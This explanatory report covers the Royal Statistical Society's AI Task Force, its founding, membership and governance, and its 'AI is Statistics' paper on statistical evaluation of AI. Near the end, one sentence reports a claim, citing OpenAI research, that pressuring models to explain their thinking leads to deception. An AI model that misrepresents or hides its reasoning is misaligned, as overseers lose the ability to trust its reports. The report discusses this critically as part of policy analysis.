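# The Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force: founding, members, remit and publications

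## Why did the Royal Statistical Society set up an AI Task Force?

The AI Task Force is a group of members of the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the UK's learned society and professional body for statisticians. It plans the Society's work on artificial intelligence and leads its policy work on the subject. It dates from June 2024, according to the Society's page *AI Task Force*. It is separate from the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers set up in 2023 to study the most advanced AI models and turned into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) later that year.

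The RSS is a charity with over 11,000 members in the UK and abroad, according to its *RSS position paper* (2025) on the government's AI plans. It sets professional standards for statisticians and data scientists, awards chartered status, accredits university degrees and campaigns for better use of evidence in government. A Council of trustees governs it. Much of the members' activity takes place in sections, which are standing groups that each cover one subject and run meetings and events on it.

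### The Society's work on AI before 2024

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) was advising Parliament on AI years before it had a task force. Its *Data science and AI* list of policy documents includes 2017 responses to a Commons inquiry on algorithms in decision-making and a Lords inquiry on AI. The Society created a Data Science Section the same year, after Andrew Garrett, who was RSS president in 2023 and 2024, made the case for it to Council. Garrett (2024) recalled in his presidential address that the Society had until then expected every section to take in data science. He wanted a separate section that would attract people from universities, government and, importantly, industry. By 2021 the section had added AI to its name.

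In 2020 the Society also looked for volunteers to run a special interest group on AI. Such groups last three years and gauge interest in a topic. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Committee members sought for new AI special interest group*, this one was to build networks, offer education and act as a focal point of expertise. The RSS's 2024 list of the groups most prominently concerned with AI did not include an AI special interest group.

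The RSS's Data Science and AI Section had a clearer influence. In January 2021 the AI Council, a committee that advised the government, published an AI Roadmap as groundwork for a national strategy, and the section asked practising data scientists what they thought of it. The section's paper, *The UK AI Strategy*, reported 284 responses and two complaints. The first was that hardly anyone who built AI products had been consulted, since the section counted only four software companies among the Roadmap's 52 contributors. The second was that the Roadmap did not mention open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, reuse and change, although 40 respondents had asked for support for it. The section's committee admitted to asking leading questions of a biased sample and made no quantitative claims. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what the section's own circle cared about but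 weak evidence about UK practitioners at large. Both complaints recurred in what the RSS wrote on AI over the next three years.

They reappeared in June 2023, when the RSS answered the government's white paper on AI regulation. Ministers had proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance or medicines, who would apply a shared set of principles. In its *RSS response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper* (2023), the RSS called government policy broadly well-intentioned but doubted that splitting the work among regulators was enough for a problem of this scale. It argued that some regulators would inevitably lag behind others, so central leadership was necessary. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, the law scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) counted the RSS among the early critics of the white paper's lack of regulatory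 ambition.

The Society thought the most important omission was evaluation, meaning the measurement of how well an AI system works, how reliably and for whom. It asked for a national centre for AI evaluation methodology. It argued that people who use an AI system need to be able to judge both the developer's claims about the system and the system's conclusions in a particular case. Without proper evaluation, they would be in the position medicine was in before the thalidomide disaster of the 1960s, when claims about a drug's safety rested on authority instead of controlled trials. Garrett later told Real World Data Science (2023), the Society's online publication for practitioners, that the idea came from the white paper's wording. The government kept promising "proportionate" regulation, he said, and nobody can make a safeguard proportionate to a risk without first estimating the risk.

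Three months after the white paper response, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) set out how much funding its proposals needed. Its *RSS evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee inquiry* (2023) was for a House of Lords inquiry into large language models (LLMs), AI models that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The RSS proposed £10 million for the evaluation centre and £250 million over three years for open-source development. Of the £250 million, it said, £50 million a year would allow good progress, because the computing power to train one reasonable LLM cost about £20 million. A further £100 million would let the UK work with models five times larger than it then could. The RSS also complained that regulators were getting new AI duties without new money, whereas Ofcom, the communications regulator, had received a £50 million budget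 increase for its work under the Online Safety Bill.

In the same evidence, the Society said that in 2020, when it engaged with the AI Roadmap, it had already called the scaling of LLMs the most pressing challenge for the UK's AI industry. In its June response, it made a weaker claim, that it had argued for open-source investment in 2021 and that this later turned out to be what LLMs required. The weaker claim fits the surviving record better. The Roadmap came out in 2021, and the section's write-up of its survey on research and development contains a good deal about open source and nothing about language models.

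### The three requests of 2024

The RSS restated these points as a short list around the general election of July 2024. It published a manifesto, *Statistics in Action*, and sent it to the party leaders, with a copy to the prime minister on 3 June. Balancing AI innovation and regulation was one of the manifesto's three themes, according to *The RSS launches its manifesto for the 2024 general election* (Royal Statistical Society, 2024). The Royal Statistical Society's *Post-election briefing* sets out three requests on AI and gives the full reasoning.

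The RSS wanted **£250 million for open-source AI**. It argued that a few large companies based outside the UK dominate AI and keep their code and training data closed. British firms find it hard to compete with them, and outsiders cannot examine what went into a system to look for bias or copyrighted material. The money would pay for a government unit of open-source developers, who would contribute to strategically important projects and take on interns, and for a fund, modelled on Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, to support outside projects. The Lords committee had raised a similar concern that February, warning that a small number of firms could "rapidly consolidate control of a critical market", as Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reported.

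The total of £250 million was the same as in 2023, but it was now meant to last a whole parliament, which can run for five years, so the yearly amount could fall from about £83 million to £50 million. It also no longer included money for computing power and data sets, which had made up much of the original estimate. The Society did not explain how it arrived at the same total after these changes.

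It answered the usual objection, that open systems are easier to abuse, by arguing that this is a reason for caution and suitable regulation, and that bad actors can abuse closed models too, with less chance of anyone noticing. That is fair, but it doesn't address the hardest part of the objection, which is that a company can withdraw a closed model or cut off an abuser, but can do neither once other people have copies of an open model.

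By 2024 the government had its own institute for testing AI, AISI, so the Society dropped its proposal for a free-standing centre. Instead, it asked AISI to fund an internal unit of statisticians and data scientists who would develop new evaluation methods. The Society praised AISI's early work, including Inspect, a software tool for testing what a model can do, but thought the methods then in use had serious limits. Tests focused on narrow tasks, and results were hard to compare because researchers used different criteria. Test data often looked little like real language, so a model could do well on the test and badly in practice. Many evaluations were done only once, before release, although AI tools can change afterwards.

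The Society used medical imaging as its worked example. An evaluator of a system that reads scans has to check that it is at least as accurate as human doctors and that it still works when the images vary. The evaluator also has to weigh sensitivity (the share of real cases the system catches) against specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), to limit both missed disease and false alarms that frighten people who are well. The RSS thought its members could help because such problems are old ones in statistics and because they have experience of estimating how far a result might be wrong.

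In both of its 2023 documents, the Society cited a precedent from the early 1990s. Public bodies were then funding many medical trials, but there was no centre of expertise on how to weigh the evidence on costs and benefits. In 1993 the NHS set up its Health Technology Assessment programme to produce good research on the cost, effectiveness and wider impact of treatments. The RSS called the programme "a massive success" that made the UK a world leader in evaluating healthcare, and saw a chance to repeat that success.

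The comparison describes the problem well, since both fields had plenty of testing but no agreed method for judging the tests. It is a less reliable guide to what a methods unit in AISI would achieve. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas the Society itself complained that AI tools change once in use. The health programme also served a national health service that could act on its findings. A methods unit in AISI would have no comparable customer, because thousands of separate companies and public bodies decide for themselves which AI to buy.

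The RSS's newer request was for **a public register of AI in the public sector**. It wanted a list of every case in which a public body uses a complex algorithm or AI tool, plus a published risk assessment wherever the tool directly affects citizens, such as in facial recognition or welfare decisions. At the time, people could find out about these tools only piecemeal. The Society gave the example of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which had to investigate for itself how the Department for Work and Pensions was using algorithms to flag possible fraud.

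In the summer of 2020, after school exams in England were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign grades. It disclosed too little about the method before results day and so, the RSS argued, missed the chance to engage with experts. Once Ofqual published the details on results day, experts, including the RSS, examined the algorithm and concluded that it was not robust enough for such an important use. The authorities abandoned it. The RSS asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, to review what had happened. The main lesson the RSS took from that review was to be open about a model's aims and limits.

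It also concluded from the case that a model can work exactly as its designers intend and still contain political decisions. Someone at Ofqual had to choose how much grade inflation to allow and how to be fair to individual students, and the public had a right to know about those choices. The two points support the request for risk assessments more strongly than the request for a register. A register entry saying that Ofqual used a grading algorithm would not have exposed the fault. Experts found it because they had the details, so the value of a register depends heavily on the risk assessments that go with it.

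### From many groups to one

The RSS could have met these requests without a task force, and most of the reasons it gave for creating one concern its own organisation. Its *AI Task Force* terms of reference name seven bodies with an interest in AI. These are four sections (Teaching Statistics, Computational Statistics and Machine Learning, Data Science and AI, and Data Ethics and Governance), the editorial board of Real World Data Science, the Campaigns Advisory Group, and the committee that handles professional standards. The Society wanted a single group to gather a representative set of views from all seven, improve communication between the sections, give them a clear channel to headquarters, and plan its AI work as a whole, which it had apparently not done before.

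The other stated reason was that Council wanted the task force to amplify "the voice of practitioners", according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Council Meeting* (2024) report for March. The Data Science and AI Section had raised this in 2021. Garrett made the same point in October 2023, just before the government's AI Safety Summit, when he said that academics and large technology companies had dominated the debate and people in smaller firms were missing from it.

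The Society also seems to have set up the task force partly to recruit members. At the annual general meeting in September 2024, the chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, listed it under "energising the membership", alongside focus groups and research into what members want, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Minutes of the 190th RSS Annual General Meeting* (2024). The same minutes report that the Society's income fell by £933,000 in 2023, with most of the fall coming from publishing. The task force's chair, Donna Phillips, said in the Society's interview, *Donna Phillips, Chair of the RSS AI Task Force*, that she hoped it would have encouraged more AI professionals to join by the end of its first year.

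The Royal Statistical Society had set up task forces before. Garrett had set up a Climate Change Task Force in 2023 to pool members' expertise, and it was publishing plain explanations of topics such as the 1.5°C warming target. Before that, his predecessor Sylvia Richardson had convened a Data Science Task Force with representatives of the relevant sections. Its three projects, listed on the Society's *Data Science Task Force* page, were professional standards for data scientists, a new journal, and the online platform that became Real World Data Science.

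Council approved the AI Task Force in March 2024, at the same meeting as the Society's new five-year strategy. The meeting was probably on 20 March, the date announced in advance in the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Council Meeting* (2023) report for November. The RSS report of the meeting itself has 20 March in its heading but 8 March in its text. The Society then invited members to apply to join or chair the group by noon on 23 April, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS launches AI Task Force* (2024). On 26 June Garrett told Council that a chair and members were in place, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Council Meeting* (2024) report for that month.

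By then the manifesto had been out for more than three weeks. On 7 August, Cumbers and Garrett sent the briefings to the new science secretary with a letter that mentioned the "recently launched" task force. The Society did not credit the task force with any part of the briefings, and it had taken much of their text on evaluation from its evidence to the Lords in September 2023, six months before Council approved the task force. The three requests came from the Society itself, and the task force inherited them.

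## Who sits on the task force, what is it for, and whom does it answer to?

The task force inherited three requests to government, but its job is wider than pressing them. The Royal Statistical Society's 2024 terms of reference for the group list seven tasks: plan the Society's AI work in line with its five-year strategy, identify chances to influence public debate and decisions, lead the development of AI policy, support work with the media, strengthen relationships with neighbouring organisations, represent AI practitioners, and support grant bids and the work that follows from them.

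### The remit in practice

In October 2025 Jonathan Everett, the RSS's Head of Policy, wrote in *RSS at the Heart of Reform, AI, and Public Understanding* that many of the people the Society dealt with did not immediately see what statistics had to do with AI. The first priority to come out of the planning was to make the case that statistics matters to AI. The RSS would then use the higher profile it hoped to gain to promote its views on evaluation and on data ethics and governance.

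The task force runs only part of the Society's work on AI. According to the Society's *Our work on artificial intelligence*, a different group, which advises on education and public engagement, leads the work on public understanding, such as a set of answers to common questions about AI and misinformation.

The task force's work on identifying openings and leading on policy has mostly been writing. In its first year, it wrote a position paper on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, took part in a panel at the UK Statistics Assembly and proposed sessions for the Society's 2025 conference, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *An Update from our AI Task Force* (2025). It later answered a consultation on the AI Growth Lab, a proposed government scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules, and produced two longer papers in 2026. The task force may not have written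 everything the RSS submitted on AI. In July 2025, Everett's *Quarterly policy update* reported a response to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, but did not connect the task force to it.

The terms of reference require a communications subgroup of the chair and up to three others to handle media work, so that a few people can agree a statement quickly. The task force does the rest of its work mainly by email and meets every quarter to check progress and set priorities.

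The terms do not name the neighbouring organisations, but the clearest examples so far come from government statistics. Members of the task force spoke to a network of government statisticians who work on quality, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Quarterly policy blog* for July 2026. The Government Statistical Service set up an AI steering group at the start of 2026, which has been "linking up" with the RSS, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*. It is unclear whether that contact is through the task force.

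To represent practitioners, the group needs to know what they want. In mid-2025 the RSS and its Data Science and AI Section surveyed members who work in AI, and Everett said the answers would inform the next quarter's work. In the next update, he attributed the new priority to the attitudes of outside stakeholders and did not mention the survey. Members may well have asked for the same priority, but the Society did not show that they had.

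The task force has made the least visible progress on grants, which are part of its remit. In its updates of July 2025 and July 2026, the Society reported no grant for AI work, though it described a project on gaps in poverty data that the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity, was funding.

### The members

The terms of reference reserve at least one seat for each of the seven RSS bodies with an interest in AI: the four sections, the editorial board of Real World Data Science, the Campaigns Advisory Group (CAG), and the Professional Affairs Committee, which shares its seat with an alliance of professional bodies that certifies data scientists. The rest are five to eight other members of the Society, chosen for their interest, expertise and understanding of policy. If each body sent one person, the task force would have 12 to 15 members. The Society also wanted a "substantial proportion"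 of the task force's members to work in industry.

The Royal Statistical Society's list of members, as it stood in June 2026, divides them into four subgroups:

| Subgroup | Aim | Members, with the RSS body they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Publicise the task force's work to members, the media and the public | Donna Phillips (chair); Janet Bastiman (vice chair; CAG); Altea Lorenzo-Arribas; Simon Asplen-Taylor |
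| Policy and ethics | Lead the development of AI policy work, build relationships with policymakers and influence AI policy | Craig Alexander (Teaching Statistics); Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons (Data Ethics and Governance); Oscar Tang; Peter Capsalis |
| Evaluation of AI models | Help the field to measure the performance and impact of AI models better, and help members to build more reliable and responsible ones | Omar Rivasplata (Computational Statistics and Machine Learning); Federico Andreis; Peter Capsalis; Jamie Fairclough; Paolo Giudici; Eugenie Hunsicker; Benjamin Mawdsley; Francis Osei; Rosemary Tate |
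| Practitioners | Encourage AI practitioners to join the RSS, support their professional development and amplify their voice | Altea Lorenzo-Arribas; Federico Andreis; William Browne (Data Science and AI); Zoe Welsh (Professional Affairs Committee) |

The task force has 18 members, counting only once Capsalis, Lorenzo-Arribas and Andreis, who each sit in two subgroups. Half of the members work on evaluation, a long-standing interest of the Society. The communications subgroup has the four people that the terms allow. The terms do not mention the other three subgroups.

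All four sections, CAG and the Professional Affairs Committee have representatives on the task force. Nobody is listed as representing Real World Data Science, though one of the other members might sit on its editorial board. In its call for applicants, the Royal Statistical Society had only "encouraged" the seven bodies to appoint someone.

The bigger departure from the rules is that 12 members, or 11 without the chair, represent no RSS body, when the limit was eight. According to the call for applicants, representatives would make up a large part of the group and individuals would have only a limited number of places, but representatives are a third of the members. This matters little for communication between the sections, since each has a representative, but it matters more for the aim of gathering a representative set of views, because most members answer to no section. The Society has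 not explained why the group grew.

The list gives no employers, so it also can't be used to check the rule about industry. Reliable accounts of the members' jobs are scarce. An older committee list on the RSS Data Science and AI Section's website describes Browne as an associate partner for data science and analytics at CF Healthcare Consulting and Bastiman as chief data scientist at Napier AI. At least two members therefore have industry jobs, and there are probably more.

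### Phillips and Bastiman

The chair, Donna Phillips, has spent most of her career as a data professional in government departments and public bodies. In her interview with the Royal Statistical Society, she listed the Office for National Statistics, the Department for Education and Ofcom, where she was head of statistics and first used data science. She then led the development of data analytics and AI at Verian, a social research agency, working closely with the company Faculty AI. She said that job fed her interest in the ethical use of AI and in its potential for social research, such as automating laborious manual work. By the time of the interview, she was working for the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner.

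Besides bringing AI professionals into the Society, Phillips hoped that in its first year the task force would give members much more content and contribute to government policy. She also planned events and wanted to ask members directly for their views. She set no numerical targets for any of these aims, so it is hard to tell what would have counted as falling short.

Janet Bastiman, the vice chair, is closer to the industry practitioner the Society said it wanted to hear from. According to *Dr Janet Bastiman*, a 2025 London Tech Week speaker profile, she has spent over two decades helping start-ups and established businesses adopt and improve AI. She has a PhD in computational neuroscience, chaired the Data Science and AI Section, and belonged to an FCA expert group on synthetic data (artificial data made to resemble real records). The terms of reference do not provide for a vice chair.

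It is unclear whether the two now share the leadership. In August 2026, the Society's page on its AI work listed Phillips as "co-chair" but named no other co-chair. A month earlier, Annie Flynn, the Society's head of content, had called Phillips "Task Force Chair" in *AI Reg Needs Statistics* (Flynn, 2026).

Under the terms of reference, the chair of the task force belongs to CAG and reports to it. But the Royal Statistical Society's *Campaigns Advisory Group*, also as of August 2026, lists Bastiman as the task force's representative and does not list Phillips. Bastiman may have become co-chair that summer. She may equally have remained vice chair and handled the reporting because she already connected the two groups, in which case "co-chair" is probably a mistake. Members might expect to read about a change in the Society's quarterly policy updates, but by the end of November it had published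 none since July.

### Who decides

Council approved creating the task force, but the task force reports regularly to CAG, a volunteer committee under the Society's vice president for external affairs, Scott Heald. Three of CAG's nine listed members represent Council. CAG sets campaign priorities, according to the Society's *Our campaigns*, and its duties include deciding which policy ideas go forward. The task force therefore leads on AI policy within limits that CAG can set. Council seems to hear about the task force mostly from the Society's leaders. In 2024 the president reported on it in June and the chief executive in November, according to the Society's summaries of those Council meetings.

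Two staff members support the group, Head of Policy Everett and the head of media and external relations. Everett, a former philosopher of science, now also speaks publicly about AI. In the Royal Statistical Society's *A conversation with the RSS Head of Policy about our work* on AI (2026), he set out the Society's case on evaluation and regulation and added his own thoughts on how AI affects reproducible research.

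The terms of reference also authorise the chair to speak for the RSS on AI, which is unusual. Under the Society's *Policy on press and social media*, updated in December 2024, the president, vice presidents and chief executive may speak for the Society, as may certain honorary officers on their own subjects. The president or chief executive can authorise others, but fellows who chair a section or sit on a committee may not issue statements on its behalf without the chief executive's approval. The policy does not mention task force chairs, so Phillips's authority presumably rests on the terms of reference. She has used it in public, for example in her 2026 guest blog, *AI is statistical. That matters*, which she signed as chair.

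The Society's formal letters have come from its leaders. On 7 October 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, and president, Andrew Garrett, signed a letter to Chi Onwurah MP, the new chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises government policy in those areas. In the letter (Royal Statistical Society, 2024), the Society introduced the new task force as a group of "AI practitioners and experts in AI ethics and governance", offered to support the committee's work on AI and enclosed briefings on its three requests. Phillips had been in post since June, but the letter did not name her.

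Cumbers and Garrett had also signed the August letter to the science secretary. The two letters suggest that the chair is authorised to speak mainly to the media and the public, while the Society's leaders formally approach government and Parliament. Two letters are too few to prove a rule, however, and the heads of an organisation normally sign its letters to senior politicians.

The task force also depends on the time of a small staff. At the end of 2025 the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, which had reached the economic response, invited Cumbers to give evidence. In January 2026 Everett wrote in *Quarterly policy blog* that much of the policy team's attention had gone on making the most of this opportunity. The unexpected invitation delayed work on the case for statistics in AI, which he had named as the first priority three months earlier. The task force still answered the AI Growth Lab consultation,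 but its main paper did not appear until March.

A job-board copy of the Royal Statistical Society's *Policy manager* advertisement from October 2025 describes a "small, dynamic" team that handles policy, press, research and campaigning. It lists five groups for the team to support, including the AI Task Force. The new manager would also spend about 40% of the job on projects with outside funding. Even if volunteers lead the policy work, they cannot keep to a timetable when the staff are busy elsewhere.

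### What the public record leaves out

The Society has not made clear who writes the papers. Its *How we work* says that members of its expert groups "help to write policy reports and submissions". Its earlier *Members' Week 2021* (2021) lists writing submissions among the tasks of staff, and the 2025 advertisement asked for someone to develop policy content with members. Staff therefore probably do a good deal of the drafting, though outsiders cannot tell how much of any particular paper they wrote.

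The bylines also leave it unclear whether the papers speak for the task force or the Society. Everett called *AI is Statistics*, the main paper of March 2026, the task force's position paper, but its text presents the argument as the Society's own. It is best understood as a task force paper that the RSS has adopted as its position. By contrast, the Society's sections may answer consultations under their own names but must not present their answers as the RSS's position, according to the RSS's *Upcoming policy consultations*.

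The terms of reference do not specify who decides whether a task force paper may carry the Society's name. CAG can choose which ideas go forward, but that is different from approving a finished text. The terms also omit who appoints the chair, how long a chair serves, and what happens if CAG or the chief executive disagrees with the task force.

Some of the group's work may be deliberately private. In *Our external affairs strategy*, published in April 2025, the Royal Statistical Society announced that it would answer fewer consultations, put more effort into private conversations with officials and wait longer before publishing its letters. It reasoned that it could achieve more by reaching officials before they had settled their proposals. So the lack of a published letter from Phillips to a minister is not good evidence that she never wrote one.

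The RSS has acknowledged that the problem goes beyond this group. In an appendix to its 2026 consultation, *Future governance*, the RSS found "a particular lack of clarity on powers and reporting" across the terms of reference of its committees and groups. Members of Council had also complained that the division of roles between staff, Council and the Executive Committee of senior officers was unclear, according to the *RSS Governance Review*.

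The proposed reforms would change whom the task force answers to. A small Board would take over as the Society's trustees, and Council would become a mainly advisory link between the Board and the members. The Board would also take over CAG's job of setting campaign priorities. Each task force would answer to Council through a named Council member, and after an initial period the trustees would review its impact and decide whether it was still needed. The AI Task Force currently has no such review date, although the Society describes task forces as groups for time-limited campaigns.

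Twenty-eight members responded to the consultation, and some wanted AI to have a more definite place in the new structure. The Society agreed to make AI and data science a named skill for trustees and a regular item on the agendas of both bodies, according to its *Themes from member consultation and resulting actions*. It also promised to publish a summary of who decides, who delivers and who is accountable, which could clarify who approves papers. By early December 2026 Council had approved the reforms, but they still needed a members' vote at a special general meeting and then the agreement of the Privy Council, which approves changes to royal charters. The Society can rewrite the task force's terms of reference without waiting for either approval, provided the new terms fit its current bylaws.

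## What does the task force mean by saying that AI is statistics?

The task force published its main paper, *AI is Statistics*, on 2 March 2026. That spring, Everett reported that it had become the Society's most widely read policy content for some time. The paper is short, and most of it follows from one description of how large language models (LLMs) work.

### The argument

The Royal Statistical Society's paper opens with Alan Turing's imitation game, the suggestion that a machine thinks, in a meaningful sense, if it can pass for a human in conversation. The task force grants that today's LLMs imitate conversation convincingly but argues that they do so by a process "fundamentally different to how humans think". An LLM builds its answer by predicting one word after another, and the task force says that it predicts the words a particular user would want to see.

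One result is that an answer can be fluent but wrong. A system that predicts plausible text can produce a plausible reference to an article that doesn't exist, and the task force regards this as the system working normally. It adds that most tools built on large models have no natural way to express doubt or indicate that a question is outside their competence.

Many models work well only on inputs that resemble their training data, and can get worse quickly and unpredictably if the population or circumstances change. The task force also warns that many AI systems learn correlations extremely well but cannot reason about cause and effect, which matters most in decisions about individuals, such as in healthcare or welfare.

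If this is right, neither a convincing answer nor a single accuracy figure is enough reason to trust a system. People also need to know how often it goes wrong, for whom and under what conditions, and those are statistical questions. Phillips made the same case for a general audience in her 2026 essay. She wanted users to ask where the data came from, how representative they are, how results might differ between groups and what happens when circumstances change.

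The task force argues that AI systems make statistical predictions, so people should use statistical methods to judge them. This is a narrower claim than the title suggests. In a footnote, the task force accepts that AI also depends on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimisation and computer science.

At one point it overstates what those methods can do. It argues that without statistical evaluation, assessing AI becomes subjective, whereas statistical tests can supply "objective thresholds" for security, accuracy, fairness and explainability, and a single score can combine all four. A test can show whether a system is probably right at least 95% of the time, but not whether 95% is good enough or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The RSS had drawn much the same lesson from Ofqual's grading algorithm.

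Flynn (2026), in *Inside 'RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence'*, reported that the first position paper in the Society's AI journal argued that some forms of uncertainty cannot be reduced to numbers. A doctor who consults a chatbot about a patient may need to know why the answer is doubtful, which a percentage will not explain.

### The methods

The task force names about fifteen methods, mostly in a phrase each. Five of them carry most of the argument.

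A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single figure. For example, a hospital model might predict that a patient will stay three to nine days, with the range calculated so that about nine in ten patients' stays fall inside it. Staff can then tell how uncertain the prediction is, which they couldn't from "five days" alone. Intervals suit numbers better than prose, because a paragraph of advice from a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a range.

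In ensemble modelling, an evaluator asks several models the same question and checks whether they agree. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computing, uses one model and switches off random parts of it on each run. Disagreement is a useful warning, but models with similar training data can agree because they make the same mistake.

Bootstrap tests show how much a result depends on which cases happened to be in the test. The evaluator draws a random sample from the original results, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this many times. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of AI marking in computer science, two people marked each of 570 exam scripts. Their totals differed by 2.61 marks out of 35 on average, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 2.37 to 2.85. The average is therefore fairly precise, but the typical disagreement varied widely between pairs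 of markers, from 0.85 marks for one pair to 3.55 for another.

Out-of-distribution detection compares each new input with the training data and flags any that look unfamiliar. A system that reads scans could use it to pass images from a new make of scanner to a doctor. The task force acknowledges that the training data of modern models generally have no public description, so outsiders have little to compare new inputs with.

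Causal inference deals with what would happen if someone acted differently. In hospital records, patients on the strongest drug may die more often because doctors give it to the sickest people. A model that learns this pattern may predict deaths well but be a bad guide to who should get the drug. Randomised experiments are the best way to avoid this problem. When researchers can't run one, they state their assumptions about what causes what and adjust their analysis accordingly. The task force suggests that one technique for doing this, the do-calculus, could test whether an AI system's conclusions are sound. It can do so only in part, because it shows which causal conclusions follow from the assumptions and the data, and the assumptions may be wrong.

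### A worked example

Suppose a council tests an AI system that checks whether housing applications are complete, and the system is right in 190 of 200 cases, or 95%. Another 200 cases would have given a slightly different figure, so the council also calculates a 95% interval. This runs from about 91% to 97%, the range of true accuracy reasonably compatible with the test.

Twenty of the 200 applications came from people who had filled in the form in their second language. The system was right in 16 of those, or 80%, and in 174 of the other 180, or about 97%. If the system were equally accurate for everyone, chance would produce a gap this large against the group in only about one in a hundred such tests, so the problem is probably real. However, a council that checked ten groups of this size would get a false alarm like this roughly one time in ten. The size of the gap is much less certain,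 because with only 20 cases the confidence interval for the group's accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%.

The council then starts using the system in a district where this group makes up half of all applicants. Expected accuracy is now midway between 80% and 97%, or about 88%. The system hasn't changed, but it will make more than twice as many errors per hundred applications as it did in the test. Because its accuracy for the group is uncertain, the true overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. If the council tested the system on 200 of the group's applications and it were again right in 80% of them, the interval for the group's accuracy would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

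Researchers have the same difficulty with small tests of leading models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 14 models attempted 25 hard problems, and seven solved between 22 and 25. The interval for a score of 23 ran from 75% to 98%, so the test could not rank those seven.

### The nine recommendations

The task force sorts its recommendations by theme. Sorted by who would have to act, they are:

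| Who would act | What the task force wants |
|---|---|
| Government | Add statistical thinking to its general AI skills training; invest in work with industry and universities on new evaluation methods; update the AI Playbook, its guide for departments, to reflect the statistical nature of LLMs |
| Schools | Make statistical thinking and evaluation a core part of digital literacy |
| Regulators | Adopt a common statistical framework for evaluating AI, which would require uncertainty quantification, subgroup analysis and robustness testing |
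| Public bodies that use AI | Provide transparent statistical evidence of how well each system performs, including its limitations |
| Anyone using AI where the stakes are high | Check whether the data in use resemble the training data, and show how the system performs when they differ |
| Government and industry | Develop methods for checking data that LLMs extract from text before anyone uses them in other models |
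| Research funders | Support work that joins statistics and mathematics to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models |

Most of what the task force wants regulators to require would have helped the invented council. An interval would have shown how little the council knew about the smaller group, and a subgroup analysis would have revealed the gap before the system reached the new district.

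The most concrete proposals are for the AI Playbook. Departments would have to quantify the uncertainty in a model's outputs and tell people about it. They would also test systems before use and monitor them afterwards. Suppliers would have to describe their training data, including known biases. The task force was disappointed that the government's new AI courses dealt entirely with particular companies' products and gave no guidance on how to question the results.

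The recommendation on high-stakes uses is hard to follow in full when a developer won't describe its training data. A hospital that buys a system built on a commercial LLM, for example, can't then check whether its patients resemble those data. It can still follow the other half of the recommendation by testing the system on its own patients and on deliberately unusual cases.

Parts of the paper needed more checking. To show why interpretability matters, the task force says OpenAI research found that forcing models to explain their thinking in English leads to deception, but it cites a Medium post rather than the research. The paper's section on evaluation welcomes "priority access for the Foundation Model Taskforce", an early name for the body that became AISI. That passage also repeats the comparison with health technology assessment. It probably dates from the Society's 2023 submissions,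 so it is a poor guide to how well developers and institutes were evaluating AI by 2026.

### Prediction and thinking

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what a model can do from how developers train it. Phillips wrote that LLMs produce "the most likely response based on what they have seen before". A natural reading is that LLMs should be good at familiar problems and poor at unsolved ones.

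In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent are numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, and their formulas look almost the same. The arithmetic needed for the determinant grows manageably with the size of the grid. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that this isn't true of the permanent, and the AI systems proved it. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson also described a new, faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, a classic problem. The three researchers who published the method credited its main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI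 model.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have copied them from their training text. Every word of them can still be called a prediction, but a mathematician also writes a proof one word after another, and nobody would conclude that the mathematician isn't reasoning. If "prediction" covers the proof of a decades-old conjecture, we learn little about a system's limits by calling it predictive.

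The description of training is also incomplete. The Royal Statistical Society's *FAQs* on AI and misinformation, by its education advisory group, explain that after a model has learned from text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Developers also reward recent models for correct solutions in mathematics and programming, which trains them to give answers that are correct as well as plausible. The task force's remark about the words a user would want to see allows for some of this later training, but Phillips's shorter version omits it.

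The proofs do not refute two of the task force's statements. One is its statement about cause and effect, because mathematics is not causal reasoning. That statement is fair for many simpler systems, such as one that predicts fraud from past records. For the leading LLMs it needs evidence, which the task force does not give.

The other is that AI differs from human thinking, and there is some evidence for this. *CogGym* (2026) compared AI models with people on experiments from 100 published papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, matched people's answers almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others on the same topic. This supports the task force's doubts about using AI to simulate focus groups. People do not always do better than AI, though. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on every category of spatial question about real images,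 while people beat all the standard models on simulated scenes. People were especially weak at judging distances in centimetres, and often answered as if an object had not moved. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

Computer-checked proofs are also an exception to the rule that judging AI takes statistics. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, and no sample or confidence interval is needed. But measuring how often a model finds such proofs still requires counting successes and failures, and most of the uses that worry the task force, such as benefits advice, have no equivalent checker.

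### Reliability and doubt

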